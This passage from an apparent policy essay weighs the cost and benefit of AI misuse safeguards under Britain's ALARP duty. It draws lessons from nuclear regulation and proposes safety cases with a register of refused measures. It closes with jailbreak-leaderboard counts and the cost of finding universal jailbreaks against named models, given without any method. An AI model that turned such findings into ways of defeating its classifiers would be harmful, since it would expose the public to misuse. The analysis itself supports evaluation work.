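Some of those discoveries would save lives, and the developer should not treat the loss of those lives as an ordinary cost. Suppose a safeguard prevents five deaths from attacks but delays treatments that would have saved eight people. If the developer values each death at £2 million, the cost is £16 million and the benefit is £10 million, a ratio of only 1.6. A factor of 3 would make the safeguard compulsory even though it leads to more deaths than it prevents. The developer should instead subtract the eight deaths from the five, which shows that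 the safeguard has no net benefit. UKOPA cites Irish guidance with a similar principle, under which an operator must balance the risk a precaution removes against any risk it creates.

### Should mass deaths count for more?

A model that causes ten separate deaths every year has the same expected harm as one with a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000. Many people would still consider the second model worse.

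The British rail industry once put a monetary value on this difference. In written answers in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, a transport minister put the value of preventing an ordinary road or rail death at £1.14 million. The industry's safety body used £3.46 million per death for accidents that killed several people and for risks that were close to intolerable, according to Hansard (2002). That is about three times as much, ignoring a small difference in price years.

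If the value per death in the worked case were tripled to £6 million, A would be worth £30 million and would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test. B's ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 12 to 4, so B would then be required under a factor of 10.

Supporters of giving extra weight to deaths in a mass attack argue that such an attack does harm that a count of the dead leaves out. It can overwhelm hospitals, close schools and businesses, and damage trust in government. But a developer can estimate many of these losses and add them to the safeguard's benefit. If it also triples the value of each death prevented, it counts those losses twice.

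The argument against giving extra weight to deaths in disasters is that each victim loses just as much whether they die alone or with a thousand others. Suppose a company has £100 million to spend and could prevent either 50 deaths in small attacks or an average of 20 deaths in rare disasters. If deaths in disasters count triple, the 20 deaths count as 60, so the company spends the money on preventing disasters and, on average, 30 more people die.

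HSE's disproportion factor already rises with the possible consequences. If a regulator set the factor at 10 because an attack could be catastrophic, and also tripled the value of each death for the same reason, the developer might have to spend 30 times the safeguard's ordinary benefit. The regulator should make only one of these adjustments.

Another option is to set a separate limit on large disasters. UKOPA describes a graph called an FN curve, which shows how often accidents that kill at least N people are expected to happen. The regulator can set a maximum frequency for each N, with much lower maximums for the largest disasters. A developer could then value every death equally when deciding how much to spend on reducing risk that is already below the limit. This seems the best arrangement for AI, though the probabilities of the largest attacks are the hardest to estimate.

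### Future people and people abroad

Governments give less weight to benefits that arrive later, a practice called discounting. At 3% a year, £103 next year is worth £100 today. Discounting hardly changes the value of a safeguard that prevents attacks this year, but it could matter for a safeguard on an open-weight model that people might use for decades.

Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) advised the Treasury to use a discount rate of 3% for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. It recommended starting at 1.5% for measures that protect society from severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, because these do the most good when society is doing badly and needs help most. Some AI misuse safeguards would be measures of this kind.

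If preventing a death 50 years from now would be worth £2 million at the time, it is worth about £500,000 today on their standard rates and about £1.05 million on their rates for protective measures. The Treasury adopted the 3% rate in October 2026, but Coverdale reports that the Treasury told officials in its new guidance not to use different rates for different types of proposal.

Discounting is a poor guide to the distant future. At a constant 3% discount rate, preventing a death in 500 years would be worth less than £1 today. Freeman and Groom recommend that officials stop relying on standard rates after 125 years and instead analyse the effects on people's welfare explicitly. They also recommend that officials publish the undiscounted benefits of long projects year by year, so that people can debate fairness between generations separately.

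Counting deaths abroad could make a bigger difference to the result. HM Treasury defines social value in terms of UK residents, who are less than 1% of the world's population. If a pandemic spread evenly, a developer that counted only UK deaths would leave out more than 99% of the victims. A safeguard worth £10 million on that basis could be worth over £1 billion if every death counted. A national regulator may have reasons to put its own residents first, but a company whose model is available worldwide has little excuse for ignoring everyone else.

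### When the estimate could be wrong tenfold

HSE expects operators to test whether a decision would change if their figures were wrong. It warns that in some cases an input could be three or more times too high or too low. If a measure's ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the acceptable ratio by a smaller factor than that, the operator has not made a compelling case for refusing the measure, unless it has already used the extreme value. In the worked case, B's ratio of 12 is only slightly above a factor of 10, so a developer that had used its best estimates would struggle to justify refusing B at that factor.

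This rule becomes very demanding when estimates can be wrong tenfold. With a factor of 10, a developer could then confidently refuse only measures that cost more than 100 times their estimated benefit. It might have to spend up to £1 billion a year on a measure like A, which it expected to prevent five deaths. Caution in the inputs multiplies caution in the factor, so a regulator should decide how much caution it wants in total.

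Part of the solution is to use the average of the possible risks, not the most likely one. For example, an estimate of 10 expected deaths could come from a 50% chance that the true figure is 1, a 45% chance that it is 10 and a 5% chance that it is 100. Half of that average comes from the 5% chance of a very dangerous model. A developer that planned for the most likely figure, 1, would reject A even at a factor of 10, but a developer that used the average would have to adopt A at a factor of 3.

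When nobody can assign those probabilities with any confidence, UKOPA advises operators to fall back on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty alone does not justify doing nothing. A developer following this advice could not reject a safeguard just because the risk was uncertain, but it would still need another way to decide how much to spend.

### Alternatives to a single cost-benefit sum

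#### Paying for better information

A developer could pay for a better estimate instead of acting on a poor one. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate what the extra information is worth. It covers the risk of errors by an AI model, not misuse, and its example is a program that detects defects in X-ray images of welds.

The researchers compared the program alone, a human inspector whom they assumed to be perfect, and a combination in which the inspector checked only the images that the program flagged for the more serious defects. They tested the program on 246 images and estimated each approach's average cost, including repairs and the failures that missed defects would cause. For a sound weld, the combination cost about £44 and the inspector £350. For a cracked weld, the inspector was cheapest at £1,350, compared with £3,156 for the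 program alone and £3,441 for the combination. If the three kinds of defect were equally common, the combination was the best choice overall only when more than about 84.5% of welds were sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues then asked how much it would be worth paying to learn the program's true error rates. A set of 100 images showing one kind of defect was worth at most £5,107. They regard the risk from the program as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. Information was most valuable where the options had similar costs, because a small discovery could then change the decision.

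The same calculation works for measure A. At a factor of 1, A is not worth adopting, because its cost of £25 million exceeds its average benefit of £10 million. But there is a 5% chance that the true risk is 100 deaths a year. In that case A would prevent 50 deaths, a benefit of £100 million, and the net gain would be £75 million. A study that revealed the true risk would therefore be worth up to 5% of £75 million, or £3.75 million, for each year of use.

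Di Francesco and colleagues do not use a disproportion factor, so their test is weaker than the traditional British one. Their method also requires knowing the probabilities reasonably well, which is easier for welds than for attackers who change tactics. It is most useful for deciding whether to pay for another laboratory trial or more testing of safeguards.

#### Choosing what holds up in most cases

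In robust decision-making, analysts test each option against many possible futures, rather than relying on one set of probabilities, and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. They can compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been. The table adds the cost of the safeguards to the cost of the remaining deaths, valued at £2 million each.

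| True risk without further measures | Neither measure | A only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death a year | £2 million | £26 million | £85.5 million |
| 10 deaths a year | £20 million | £35 million | £90 million |
| 100 deaths a year | £200 million | £125 million | £135 million |
| Largest regret | £75 million | £24 million | £83.5 million |

A has the smallest maximum regret. If the developer adopts A and the risk turns out to be low, it has wasted £24 million, but if it refuses A and the risk turns out to be high, society is £75 million worse off. A therefore looks sensible even without a disproportion factor or an estimate of how likely each row is.

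Somebody still has to decide which cases to include. If analysts add a case with 1,000 deaths a year, A's largest regret rises to £440 million and adopting both measures becomes the best choice. A company could leave out the worst case to save money, or a campaigner could add a more extreme one to force more spending. The method is a useful check on the ordinary sum, but an independent person needs to choose the cases.

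#### Requiring the best technology

Koessler and colleagues mention best available technology as another way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A developer would have to use the most effective safeguard it could obtain, without first estimating how many deaths it would prevent. This would be easier to enforce when risk estimates are poor, and the standard would rise whenever somebody invented a better safeguard.

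It also leaves out most of the information about value for money. In the worked case, A costs £5 million per death prevented and B costs £24 million, but the developer might have to adopt both if both were available. An exception for unaffordable technology would take cost into account again, but without comparing it with the benefit.

"Best" can be ambiguous too, because the classifier that blocks the most attacks may also block the most medical research. A "best available technology" standard would work better for a narrow task where the main options have similar side effects, such as protecting customers' accounts from theft. For a safeguard that blocks a whole subject, the developer needs to know what the public gains from blocking it.

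### Does possible extinction justify any cost?

Some people fear that AI could help someone cause human extinction, for example with an engineered pathogen. If extinction would be an almost unlimited loss, it seems that no safeguard could cost too much, and the duty to reduce the risk would never end.

Even if only people alive today count, very small reductions in the risk of extinction are worth a lot. At £2 million per life, the lives of 8 billion people are worth £16,000 trillion. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would therefore be worth £16 billion, and reducing it by one in a billion would be worth £16 million. If the future could hold a thousand times as many people as are alive now, and their lives counted equally, each figure would be a thousand times larger.

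The duty, however, compares a safeguard's cost with the risk it removes, no matter how terrible the worst outcome might be. A developer would need some evidence that a particular classifier made extinction less likely. No experiment could distinguish a reduction of one in a billion, worth £16 million, from a reduction of one in a trillion, worth £16,000. HSE also expects employers to deal with reasonably foreseeable hazards, not purely speculative ones.

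A safeguard may also have a tiny chance of causing harm. Blocking biology research might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and strict rules might drive users to a less careful developer. Someone who includes a one-in-a-billion benefit must also include one-in-a-billion harms, and may be unable to tell whether the benefit or the harms are larger.

Treating the loss as unlimited also would not help a developer decide what to do first. Money and skilled people are limited, so society cannot fund every safeguard regardless of cost. It would still have to compare how much each safeguard reduces the risk for a given cost, which is the comparison the objection was supposed to make unnecessary.

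The value of preventing a fatality is also unsuitable for a loss this large, because it comes from the small amounts people pay to avoid small risks. The £16,000 trillion figure is more than 100 times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Freeman and Groom similarly advise against relying on standard discount rates for projects large enough to change the whole economy.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing this risk can be justified, even if the benefits to future generations are ignored. American policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic,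 when the country in effect gave up about 4% of its output to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

That conclusion depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. If it hardly reduces it, even a large danger does not justify a large budget. Jones also considers spending by a whole country, so his figure does not settle whether one developer should buy one safeguard. But it shows that the values ordinarily placed on preventing deaths can justify a great deal of spending, even if extinction is not treated as an infinite loss.

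A credible chance of extinction would usually breach the upper threshold. With 8 billion people alive, an annual extinction risk of one in 400 million amounts to 20 expected deaths a year, which is the whole limit in the worked case. A developer that believed its model posed a larger risk could not keep it in use by arguing that safeguards were too expensive. Below that level, the extinction risk is too small to measure, so the developer would have to base its decision mainly on the more ordinary attacks that a safeguard could prevent.

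## Has the duty led to excessive caution in nuclear regulation?

Nuclear power is the longest-running test of the concern that people under a continuing duty to reduce risk can never stop adding precautions. British regulators have applied the duty to nuclear plants for decades, and both Britain and the United States now want to cut it back because they think it makes reactors too expensive. Critics have good examples of costly measures that protected almost nobody. It is harder to show that the duty caused them, because in the clearest cases the operator could probably have refused the measure under the duty's own test.

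### From a one-in-a-million risk to a radiation dose

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) turns HSE's three bands into nine numerical targets that inspectors can compare with a plant's design. The targets cover normal operation, faults and accidents. Each has an upper level, the Basic Safety Level, and a lower one, the Basic Safety Objective. ONR may shut down a plant that exceeds the upper level. Once a plant is below the lower level, ONR considers further scrutiny a poor use of its inspectors' time.

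Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, explains how ONR set the lower level for people outside a nuclear site. ONR started from HSE's lower threshold, a one-in-a-million annual chance of death. It then used the linear no-threshold model, the standard assumption in radiation protection that every dose carries some risk of cancer and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Under this model, each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The dose that matches the threshold is therefore

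0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv), a year

The same model gives the risk from other doses.

| Dose | mSv | Added chance of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's lower level for the public, per year | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Highest recommended planning figure for one source, per year | 0.3 | 1 in 67,000 |
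| British legal limit for the public, per year | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average person in Britain, all sources, per year | 2.7 | 1 in 7,400 |
| British legal limit for workers, per year | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

ONR's lower level, 0.02 mSv a year, is less than a hundredth of the average person's yearly dose, nearly all of which comes from nature and medical procedures. Fingleton calls that level overly conservative, but the comparison shows only that the dose is small. Under the linear model, an extra 0.02 mSv adds the same risk whatever dose a person already receives, and whether that risk is worth removing depends on the cost.

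Fingleton also compares ONR's figure with the 0.1 to 0.3 mSv that Canadian and Japanese operators typically use. The Canadian and Japanese figures are ceilings for planning, and operators are still supposed to reduce doses below them where they reasonably can. ONR's 0.02 mSv is the level at which inspectors stop pressing for further reductions, so one would expect it to be lower.

The legal duty still applies below the lower level, but the operator may stop before reaching 0.02 mSv if getting there would cost too much. Fingleton reports that the industry has in practice used a disproportion factor of 10 at the upper level and 1 at the lower, so the duty is supposed to be least demanding where the risk is smallest.

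### How standards ratchet upwards

Fingleton says the duty often works differently, sometimes acting like "a ratchet that demands ever-lower risk levels", even when the benefits are negligible.

Fingleton's best evidence is the 2006 revision of ONR's principles, which lowered the dose targets to match a fall in the industry's average doses, although estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly. If operators respond to a target by cutting doses, and the regulator responds to the lower doses by cutting the target, the process has no natural end. Defenders of the targets reply that the lower levels only show inspectors when to stop. Fingleton answers that operators and inspectors both treat them as goals that a design has to reach.

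Relevant good practice can tighten in the same way. Once a new plant has an extra safety feature, inspectors may expect the next plant to have it too, even if the risk is no greater. Fingleton gives the example of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Its spent fuel pool is high up in the building, as is standard for reactors of this type. Some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design, had a 30-centimetre limit on lifts. They suggested alternatives including a second lifting system, major changes to the building and a ramp, one version of which would have been 230 metres long. Fingleton considers these grossly disproportionate and says some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the dispute took a lot of time and money.

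In that case the duty led to the right answer, though slowly. It seems to have led to the wrong one in another dispute over the same reactor, when the designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation in two areas. Fingleton says this was done at great expense and reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he means the limit for the public, the reduction was 0.0001 mSv a year.

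By a rough calculation, this was worth little. Under the linear model, 0.0001 mSv adds a 1 in 200 million chance of death. If the filters spared 100,000 people that dose every year for 60 years, they would prevent 0.03 deaths, worth about £68,000 at HSE's current value for a fatal injury. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would have had to spend no more than about £680,000. Fingleton doesn't give the price of the filters, but if it was well above that, the duty did not require them.

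Fingleton says companies install equipment that the law lets them refuse because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to resist. Regulators suffer if something goes wrong but gain nothing when a project finishes on time. Operators often estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk, but they seldom compare this with a proper estimate of its cost, so they have no figures to support an objection.

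Companies that do argue can succeed under the same legal duty. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

Some caution about this evidence is sensible. The government had asked Fingleton's taskforce to find ways to deliver nuclear projects faster without compromising safety, and he took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. His report also does not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people in the industry would speak openly. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the inspectors would describe these disputes the same way.

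### Britain looks for a stopping point

Fingleton's main remedy is a legal direction that would require ONR's inspectors to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". He considered creating a "safe harbour", a fixed dose at which a risk would always count as ALARP, but decided that this presumption would be enough.

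The difference matters when a safeguard is cheap. Suppose a plant exposes its neighbours to 0.015 mSv a year, and a £500 change to a valve would halve that. A safe harbour would let the operator skip the change, whereas under a presumption an inspector could at least argue that the low price was a compelling reason to act.

Fingleton also wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, partly because of Lord Mance's criticism in Baker v Quantum Clothing. The new test would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could do, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. ALARP does not explicitly count the wider benefits of nuclear power. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, the plant under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, which also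 damages people's health. A small safety improvement that delayed the reactor could therefore do more harm than good.

The UK government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, but its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), was more cautious. It asked an expert panel to consider whether the presumption would be appropriate and to report by June. It also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas Fingleton had wanted a different test.

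In its response, the government agrees that 0.02 mSv is too strict, but promises to keep the linear model, the legal dose limits and HSE's general thresholds. The 0.02 mSv figure is HSE's lower threshold divided by the model's risk per sievert, so the government can't raise it while using the same two numbers. It would have to let ONR set its dose targets in some other way, which the panel was also to examine. The government also claims that the current target leads to upgrades with "no health benefits". Under the linear model, any reduction in dose has some benefit, though it may be far too small to justify the cost.

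Progress has been slow. The Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). At the end of September, the promised clarification of how to define risk was more than 90 days late. In November, the government still planned to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*).

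ONR has moved faster on the parts it controls. It has published a new policy on how its inspectors use relevant good practice, which emphasises that this is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has also revised its guidance on safety cases to encourage clearer, more proportionate arguments. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026), ONR consulted on new assessment principles over the summer and expected to publish them in December. The government wanted those principles to reflect the panel's findings, so if the panel reports late, ONR could be revising its numbers before anyone has settled what they should mean.

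Fingleton and the government both say they do not intend to weaken safety. But *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, an analysis by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, says regulators may come to accept some risks that would now stop a licence application. That would give up some safety, which could still be worthwhile if the extra risk is tiny and the saving is large.

### The United States removes ALARA

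The United States is going further. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, to reconsider the linear model and the rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026. In July, the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations. The rule has applied for 50 years and covers hospitals and universities as well as power plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation safety practice* (2026).

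The NRC would keep its annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, but it proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach". National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) describes this as a set of requirements, such as training or individual dose monitoring, that apply once expected doses pass certain percentages of a limit. Operators would know in advance what each level of exposure required, and they would no longer have a general duty to look for other reasonable ways to reduce doses.

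The NRC says that nobody could tell how much reduction was enough under ALARA, and that the rule led to inconsistent practice, subjective enforcement and spending that did not meaningfully improve safety. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to telling drivers that the limit is 55 miles per hour but that they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. In WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey acknowledges that people disagree about what is "reasonable", but she considers the original idea fair.

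The analogy supports Nieh's argument less than it seems to. American drivers generally do have to drive below the posted limit in fog or on ice, and courts are able to decide what speed was reasonable. The problem arises when an official keeps asking drivers to slow down by another five miles per hour on a clear road, without stating the drawbacks of a slower journey.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, makes the main case for keeping ALARA. He argues that without it, companies would lose their incentive to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public. He also warns that parts of the proposal, especially its changes to the standards for radioactive emissions, could permit higher doses in some cases.

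The NRC replies that companies will still want low doses, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. This is a reasonable answer for workers but a weaker one for the public, since an operator's costs do not rise in the same way when someone off-site receives a slightly higher dose. The industry's trade association says its members will keep reducing doses anyway. That may be true of established companies with good habits, but it is harder to count on from new ones.

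The NRC accepts that some risk remains below its dose limits but no longer wants a general duty to reduce it. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency considered and rejected a "go/no-go" system based only on fixed limits, because the science does not support a dose below which radiation carries no risk. It kept the linear model for the same reason. At the public limit of 1 mSv, that model implies a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer from each year's exposure.

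The proposal was apparently still not final in early December 2026. Public comments closed on 31 August, and WXXI News reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The NRC has completed other parts of its overhaul, including new procedures for contested licensing cases, which it published in final form in November (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). If the radiation rule is also finalized, dose records should eventually show whether Lyman is right.

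### How much of the cost comes from the duty?

Some critics blame the duty for most of what has gone wrong in British nuclear construction. The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* argues that ALARP gave regulators no reason to weigh safety against cost or time. It points out that Hinkley Point C is £17 billion over budget and had about 7,000 design changes, while France built the same design for 27% less and Finland for 53% less. It recommends that Britain scrap ALARP.

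The comparison with France and Finland does not show that a continuing duty is the cause. Both countries also require operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, as most countries do. If they build more cheaply, the reason must be how British regulators apply the duty, or something else. The institute credits France and South Korea with building the same design repeatedly, which Britain has not done. It also does not say how many of the 7,000 changes resulted from ALARP.

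There are other causes too. Britain went 22 years between starting up Sizewell B and breaking ground at Hinkley Point C, and most of the skilled workers retired or left in the meantime. Fingleton also identifies four regulatory problems besides disproportionate decisions: too many regulators, badly designed laws, slow government departments and weak incentives for companies to control costs.

Some of the most striking waste comes from other laws, so abolishing ALARP would not have prevented it. Hinkley Point C has spent £700 million on protecting fish, as its planning consent requires. Modelling by EDF, the company building the plant, suggests this will save about one salmon every twelve years and up to about 550 other fish a year.

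Fingleton says the dose targets have "substantial cost implications", but his chapter on risk gives no total. The government expects better coordination, repeated designs and more proportionate environmental permits to save hundreds of millions of pounds at Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, the plant that will follow it. Even a saving of £900 million would be about 5% of Hinkley's cost overrun. But the government's estimate covers future savings, and much of the extra cost of excessive caution may already be built into Hinkley's design. Nobody appears to have separated the cost of the duty from other costs.

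The evidence that ratcheting happens is better than the evidence on how much it costs. A paper from Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, makes much the same complaint about ALARA as Fingleton makes about ALARP, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Yet American operators could generally refuse a measure without proving gross disproportion. The problem seems to arise under either test, so Britain is unlikely to fix it just by changing the legal wording.

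### What carries over to AI misuse

Attackers look for ways around a classifier, so an AI developer that does nothing may see its risk rise. Some of the improvements that a regulator asks for would only bring the risk back to where it was. Radiation does not adapt in this way, and a shield that halves a dose this year will normally do the same next year. An AI regulator might therefore have to make a series of new demands just to keep the risk from rising, whereas a similar series from a nuclear regulator could show that it has lost its sense of proportion.

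Nuclear regulators also know much more about what they are regulating. Instruments can measure a worker's dose, and decades of research link high doses to cancer. The effect of very low doses is still uncertain. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, explains that about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, which makes a tiny increase extremely hard to detect. But ONR can derive a figure like 0.02 mSv and check a design against it. For AI misuse, there is no accepted formula for converting a classifier's failure rate into a number of deaths.

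This makes a ratchet easier to start and harder to recognise. Without an agreed figure for when the risk is low enough, an inspector can always ask for one more safeguard. A company can just as easily declare its risk broadly acceptable based on an estimate that is ten times too low. Fingleton's presumption would protect companies from endless requests for safeguards, but it would expose the public to risks that companies have underestimated.

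The presumption would also allow far more harm in AI than in nuclear power. An annual risk of death of one in a million per person means one expected death a century among 10,000 people living near a nuclear plant, but 60 a year if AI misuse exposes everyone in a country of 60 million to that risk. A presumption for AI would therefore have to depend on total expected harm, not on the risk to each person.

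Commercial pressure also differs between the two industries. A nuclear operator with few competitors may install a useless filter to keep its regulator happy. An AI company that blocks too many legitimate requests can lose customers within days, so it has more reason to resist a regulator's demands, whether the demands are good or bad. An AI regulator would still be in much the same position as a nuclear one. People would blame it for an attack it failed to prevent, but they might never hear about medical research delayed by false refusals. It would be as prone to excessive caution as ONR unless it had to estimate those losses before asking for another safeguard.

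The 2006 targets also suggest that one company's lower jailbreak rate is not enough by itself to justify expecting similar protection from other developers. Those dose targets, in ONR's principles, were mistakenly tightened because the industry had improved, without any new evidence that the remaining risk was worth the cost of removing. Anthropic gave regulators a good reason to expect similar protection from other developers when it cut the extra computing for its classifiers from about 24% to 1%, because the protection then required little extra computing.

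## Who would decide that enough has been done, and on what evidence?

A developer with a continuing duty would have to show that its model's misuse risk is below the upper threshold and that no further safeguard is reasonably practicable. It could argue both claims in a safety case. Outside testers can already check parts of the threshold claim. To check the second claim, they would need to know which safeguards the developer rejected and why, but no AI law clearly requires the developer to record this. The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers to investigate a company, but no regulator has settled what counts as good practice for misuse safeguards.

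### A safety case with two claims

After industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that detailed design rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of a whole system, so safety cases spread as an alternative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope identifies the model, its users and its safeguards. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as an annual chance below 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the evidence, which is the fourth part, shows that the model meets those objectives. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise, much as British law makes an employer prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

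The claim that risk is below the threshold depends on many smaller claims. In the misuse safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote for a hypothetical developer, the developer must show that its model adds risk only by helping novices along one route to harm, that its tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work, that the safeguards will stay in place, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A reviewer can challenge any of these claims without redoing the whole uplift calculation.

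It is harder to show that nothing more is reasonably practicable, because nobody can list every possible safeguard. A developer can only show that it searched well. It might ask its own engineers, study what rivals have published, invite suggestions from outside testers, and explain why it rejected any measure it found. A regulator could reasonably limit the claim to measures that a competent search would have found, since otherwise a company would be at fault for missing an idea that nobody had thought of.

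### The register of refused measures

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the hazard logs that safety engineers already keep, in which an organisation tracks the hazards it must deal with and assigns someone to reduce each one. A similar register for the continuing duty to reduce risk would also record the measures the developer decided not to take. For each of these, it would need to give the reason, the estimates behind that reason, and the date or event that reopens the decision.

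Suppose the developer in the ransom example has introduced identity checks for certain accounts, reducing expected harm to $25 million a year. It then considers extending the checks to all accounts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Check the identity of every customer |
| Decision | Refused on 1 December 2026 by the head of safety |
| Estimated benefit | Gangs' success rate falls from 2.5% to 2.4%, which prevents $1 million of harm a year (range $0.3 million to $3 million) |
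| Estimated cost | $40 million a year: $15 million for the checks and $25 million in lost time and lost use for honest customers |
| Reason | The cost is 40 times the benefit, and the disproportion factor is 10 |
| Reopen | On 1 June 2027, or sooner if the cost falls to $10 million, the estimated benefit rises to $4 million, or the company learns of more than 40 successful attacks in a year |

The refusal holds even at the top of the developer's range, where the cost is about 13 times the benefit. But a benefit of $4 million instead of $3 million would reverse it, so a reviewer should ask where the $3 million figure came from before examining the cost of the checks.

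A company could also make its register misleading by filling it with absurd measures that are easy to refuse, so that its search looks thorough, and leaving out the awkward ones. A reviewer could guard against this by asking outside testers for their own lists of measures and checking whether the best suggestions appear in the register. Listing the closest decisions first would also help, since those are the most likely to be wrong.

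### Do safety cases only produce paperwork?

Some safety engineers think safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* responds to two criticisms of safety cases from AI researchers. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. This worry is understandable, since a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer need only produce one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop".

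The reply accepts that safety cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company wanted to do. It blames this partly on how AI researchers have borrowed the method. They tend to write the safety case at the end, to justify releasing a finished model in which tests have found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions at every stage of its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Their safety case begins with the design and continues until the aircraft is retired, so collecting evidence is the main work of a safety case, not an alternative to it.

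This answers Bowen and colleagues well, because testing in those industries continues after release. It is less convincing against Greenblatt, because it describes a well-made safety case. A company with a launch date may still collect mostly favourable evidence, however early it starts, so someone with different incentives has to review the safety case.

It is still important to start the register early. A developer that opened it only at release could truthfully record that filtering the training data would be grossly expensive, but only because it had missed the chance to do so cheaply before training.

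An earlier AI paper suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. A company could still use a more modest version, assigning one person to argue for each important safeguard that it plans to refuse.

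### Four possible judges

| Judge | Information | Incentives | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly everything about the model, its users and the cost of safeguards | Wants to release on time and keep customers | Can change or withdraw the model at once |
| Outside evaluator | Its own attacks on the model and whatever the company shares | Wants a reputation for accuracy, but may also want the company's business | Can publish its results |
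| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Fears blame for an attack more than for blocked research, and may face political pressure | Can impose fines or restrictions where the law allows |
| Court after harm | Internal documents and testimony about one case | Independent, but knows that the attack happened | Can order compensation or punishment, often years later |

#### The developer

Only the developer can write the register, because only its staff know what they considered. But the developer is a poor final judge of its own decisions to refuse safeguards, because each refusal saves it money or trouble. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. If no specific person has the authority to refuse a safeguard,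 it is also hard to find out later who refused it and why.

#### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can learn a lot about safeguards without a company's help. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

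| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

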